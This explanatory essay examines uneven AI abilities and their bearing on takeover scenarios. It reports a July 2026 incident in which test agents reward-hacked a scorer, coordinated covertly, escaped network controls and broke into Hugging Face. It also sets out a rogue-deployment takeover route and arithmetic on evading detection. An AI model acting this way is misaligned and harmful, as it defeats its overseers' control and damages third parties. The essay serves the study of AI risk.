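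AI can improve in a crashing wave, where models go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow set of tasks, or in a rising tide, where they improve by similar amounts on many tasks at once. Making a task ten times as long lowered models' success rate by only 6.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. If success fell with task length as steeply as it typically does on METR's software tasks, the drop would be about 43 points. Newer models also improved by nearly the same amount on short and long tasks, as in a rising tide.

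Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks they studied by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, an assumption they consider optimistic.

The same data show very rapid growth when progress is measured by time horizon, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. Because the curve is so flat, a ten-point gain in success rate means that models now reach the old 60% rate on tasks about 40 times as long. Task length therefore doubles roughly every 2.7 months, the figure Mertens and colleagues report. Over the same period, a worker would notice that the model's drafts are acceptable somewhat more often.

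The study is good evidence against sudden change in routine text work, but it provides little evidence about the five weaknesses. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and the models answered in text without operating anything. These limits exclude much of the work that requires vision or physical judgement. Workers also estimated the task lengths, and errors in those estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is.

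### Could automated research close the remaining gaps?

Some people expect AI progress to speed up once AI can do the research itself, and slow progress so far is consistent with that view. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) calls the rapid arrival of general superintelligence after automated research "almost the default story of AI progress", but argues that automating research isn't enough to get there.

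Automating AI research would require some of the abilities that AI still lacks. According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, most of a researcher's tasks depend on acting independently, handling images and other media, and staying coherent over long periods. A system that could do the whole job would already have overcome several of the weaknesses it was supposed to fix, so automated research could only speed up progress on those that remained.

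This objection is weaker when AI automates only part of the research. An AI system doesn't need good vision to write a simulator, generate training examples or run thousands of experiments on a vision model. People can supply what it lacks. Faster research could help with a weakness even while the system doing the research still has it, as long as someone can measure progress on it.

Toner expects differences in how easily results can be measured to be one of the main reasons AI's abilities stay uneven. A program can check a proof, but a business strategy may take years to show results. Other work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into a prompt. She describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university systems, where some of the guidance is out of date, and who has to know whom to call when something goes wrong. Hostile opponents and the need for hands-on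 experimentation make other work difficult for AI. Toner argues that AI may gain these abilities at very different times, not that it will never gain them.

Readers of *Current Limitations of LLMs* disagreed about how much fixing one weakness would improve performance on other tasks. One argued that laboratories train specifically for any test that becomes important, so a high score on it no longer indicates general ability. On this view, models have mastered only small, isolated sets of the many tasks humans do. Another replied that models learn the whole category a test represents, and that there may be only a few dozen categories. If a year of attention can fix the weaknesses in any one category, a system skilled at improving itself could soon fix the rest.

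There is evidence for both positions. Training on synthetic clocks didn't help models read real ones, and Claude Opus 5's large lead on ARC-AGI-3 shrank on a private collection of puzzle games. But GPT-6 Astra's gains extended from games to robot arms, which would be surprising if each test required separate work. The best way to find out which pattern is more common would be to test models on private tasks that no company had reason to train for.

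The claim that AI weaknesses disappear suddenly holds up only for individual weaknesses. A low score can rise to near human level within months if models already have most of the necessary abilities and developers can identify and measure what is missing. This has happened with unfamiliar games and, in part, with clock reading. Strict tests hide early progress, so several years of low scores are weak evidence that a weakness will last several more.

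The claim that the remaining weaknesses will all disappear together has much less support. Astra's broad improvement supports it, but other strong models from the same period improved on some of these abilities and not on others. Automated research could change this pattern, and no existing data can rule that out. The claim would become more likely if new models from several companies improved on vision, physical prediction and self-assessment at once, without training aimed at each.

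## What do the remaining weaknesses mean for scenarios of AI takeover?

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain lasting control over a society's important institutions against people's wishes. The remaining weaknesses make some steps of a takeover much harder than others. An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time can still break into a computer network if it can keep trying. It would be far less likely to stay hidden inside a company for a year, because one visible mistake could expose it. Weak vision and poor prediction of physical events offer little protection against the digital steps of a takeover.

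### What would a takeover require?

An older example is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that power would help, takes control of the world and turns everything into paperclips, including the resources people need to survive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors published a much more detailed story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, a leading AI company automates its own research, and its models then improve very quickly. In one of the two endings, models with goals of their own win the trust of the company and the US government and eventually kill almost everyone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that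 a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely.

Ajeya Cotra helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she describes a route to takeover that starts inside an AI company:

1. Agents establish a rogue deployment, meaning that they keep running inside the company without its knowledge.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring.
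3. The company hands more and more work to these models, until they control its operations and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and militaries come to depend on the same models, which could then seize hard power.

All three stories presuppose the abilities in the table.

| Ability | Why a takeover would need it | Weakness that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long autonomous plans | The plan runs for months or years without help | Finishing long tasks |
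| Consistent execution | One mistake may expose the plan | Finishing long tasks, inconsistency between runs |
| Adapting to surprises | People change their systems and respond to attacks | Learning unfamiliar environments |
| Judging one's own odds | Acting too early could ruin the plan | Judging the chance of being right |

Weaknesses in seeing, spatial reasoning and physical prediction hardly matter for the first three steps of Cotra's route, which involve code, messages and computer accounts. They matter more in the paperclip story, where the AI has to run mines and factories, though it could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them. To do without people altogether, an AI would need robots that could keep power stations and chip factories running, which is far beyond the short robot tasks that GPT-6 Astra has solved.

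### One success or no failures

The difference between pass@k and pass^k, which matters to anyone who uses an agent at work, matters here too. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a system, its chance of getting in at least once in five independent tries is:

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

If it instead has to complete five steps in a row, each with a 30% chance, and any failure ends the attempt, its chance is:

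0.3^5 = 0.2%

Many real attacks lie somewhere in between, because a failed try ends the attack only if somebody notices and responds. Let s be the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that it fails and defenders notice. If they then stop all further tries, the chance of success within n tries is:

s/(s + d) × (1 − (1 − s − d)^n)

The table shows the result for an agent that succeeds on 30% of its tries.

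| Share of failed tries that defenders notice | Success within 5 tries | Success with unlimited tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% | 46% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

Retrying helps an AI greatly when the defender is inattentive, but not when the defender catches every failure. It also helps less when errors repeat, as they do if every copy of a model lacks the same skill.

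The risk of exposure accumulates over time. A rogue deployment with a 1% chance of exposure each day has only a 3% chance of staying hidden for a year. Using a large number of agents makes a break-in likely but also makes it hard to conceal. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance per day of giving the group away, the group has a 37% chance of getting through a single day unnoticed.

Poor self-assessment matters most when an AI has only one chance. A record of past results can correct an agent's inflated forecasts, but there is no record for a first attempt at taking over a company. An overconfident AI would therefore probably act too early. Its failed attempt might warn people but could still do a great deal of damage.

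### The network-attack range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. Attacking its simulated company network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

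A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 60% success rate has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. An attacker with a 30% success rate would need five tries for about the same chance.

If all 32 steps were equally hard and any error ended the attempt, a rise from 30% to 60% would require only a small improvement in success per step, from 96.3% to 98.4%. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rise precisely, and a model with an unchanged success rate of 45% could easily produce both results. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides stronger evidence of improvement. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and the later one completed it in 3 of 10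 attempts.

Agents are also more reliable at some kinds of hacking than at most long tasks. AISI has six narrower cyber tasks that it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The sample is small, and AISI has timed few people on these tasks. But how much unreliability would hold back AI attackers depends partly on how reliable models are at hacking in particular.

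The attacks on simulated networks show what agents can do when failure has no consequences, which corresponds to the first row of the table above. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for actions that would have set off a security alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defenders, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

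### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the models together got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

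Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

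The agents weren't trying to take over anything. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to get a passing score from the automatic scorer anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Teamwork made the unreliability of individual agents less important. Some agents coordinated hundreds of others, and the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Agents also volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. A group that can hand over unfinished work doesn't need any member with a long time horizon, and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* also notes that some projects continued after the agents that began them had stopped running.

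The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer for any task, but they didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Hundreds of them attacked another company to get around this check, which, according to METR, OpenAI had never built. This misunderstanding made them more dangerous, since agents that had understood the scorer would have had no reason to attack.

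It is less clear whether the incident was easy to detect. Hugging Face noticed more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, and ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) describes them as loud and bad at hiding. But Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that two later generations of agents continued the effort and went undetected for weeks. OpenAI admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The relevant number in the earlier formula is how many failures defenders act on, which can be far fewer than they could have seen.

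METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any removal that was important to the conclusions. The investigation stopped at July 13, so the findings don't cover what happened afterwards.

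Cotra thinks that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is comparing the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their willingness to deceive. She expects that within six months agents will be able to start a rogue deployment. Her percentage is an impression, since no scale exists for measuring the distance to a takeover. It is also little evidence of how reliable the agents are. They may need to succeed only once to start a rogue deployment, but the later steps she describes require them to stay hidden while the company replaces its models and changes its security.

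### Will unreliable systems fail visibly first?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, expect AI to change the world over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that an organisation won't let a system make important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, they expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system with such poor judgement would never get the power it has in the paperclip story.

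A capable AI could understand what people want, behave well in every early test and pursue its own goal later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception, and safeguards outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls, limit what it can do. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because we don't yet know whether the risk is above zero and research could help settle this.

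Unreliability strengthens their argument, because a model has to behave well every time to deceive its testers, and today's agents can't reliably do even ordinary tasks. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model will be tested before it can do harm. The July attack happened during a test, and it involved a model that no customer had used and that nobody had decided to trust with anything important.

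In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan say they think known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They don't consider the problem solved, because more capable agents will require better methods. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how AI companies are run. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest in it.

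### Will the gaps close, or will AI work around them?

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agree that current systems are unreliable. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect such flaws to disappear at some point, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

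The failures of today's agents matter for when the takeover in *AI 2027* could happen, but they don't refute it, because it happens after AI has become reliable. The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. In 2025, the three authors' median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than in their scenario.

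The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the argument about early tests. It argues that cautious hospitals and courts may wait for proof of reliability, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. The users that matter most in the project's scenario are AI companies, governments and militaries, and AI companies can use their latest models immediately. The July attack supports this point.

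The two groups also disagree about how AI could become reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe. The *AI 2027* team answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current systems learn from data. They expect AI that does AI research to improve that efficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will remove the need for real-world experience, though they accept in *Asterisk* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

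The two arguments are plausible for different steps of a takeover. Models can practise hacking thousands of times in simulated networks, where a program checks the result and failure has no consequences. Fast improvement at hacking is therefore likely, and AISI has measured it. An AI can't practise secretly taking over a real company in the same way, because a failed rehearsal could get it shut down. Simulations may help, but they would have to include the colleagues, habits and security teams of a real company.

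An AI might also avoid its weaknesses instead of overcoming them. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, expects people to build new sequences of tasks in which AI is good at every step. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time. The whole plan succeeds 9% of the time. If three steps at 99% can replace the weak one, the plan succeeds 88% of the time, even though the AI's abilities haven't improved. Coey is writing about ordinary jobs, but the same arithmetic applies to an attack. But some steps have no substitute. A plan that people would stop if they knew about it can succeed only if they don't find out in time.

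### Are unreliable agents dangerous in themselves?

Others consider capable but unreliable agents a hazard whether or not they could ever take over. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that models are now powerful enough for failures in testing to affect real systems. The Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the jaggedness index also argue that safety requires developers to measure uneven abilities. A person who is excellent at breaking into networks usually understands what a break-in means for its victims, but we can't infer that understanding from a jagged model's hacking ability.

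People who reject the idea that machines have motives can share this concern. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by self-described non-experts, finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, but argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to blaming the agents at all. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she argues that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident, and that calling the models autonomous lets the company avoid responsibility. She may be right about prevention, but a preventable accident still shows what agents do when precautions fail. Anthropic and Meta later admitted similar failures with their own systems, according to ITPro.

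People who hold this view can reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that trouble may become visible only after it has done damage. A failed attack on a hospital's computers would give other hospitals a useful warning, but only after a disaster at the one attacked. The same people can reply to *AI 2027* that AI could do harm before strong AGI arrives, so plans built around that arrival may neglect accidents that could happen this year.

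Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that accidents of this kind have familiar remedies, such as liability, security standards and limits on access, and that the disclosed damage in July was small. *AI 2027* can answer that people recover from accidents but might never regain control from an AI more capable than they are. It expects safeguards outside the model to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it puts more weight on alignment, training AI to act in line with human values.

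In Asterisk, the two groups agree that people should treat every current AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. Cotra worries that future agents may hide from people as carefully as the July agents tried to hide from the scorer. She doubts there will be another warning as clear before it is too late.
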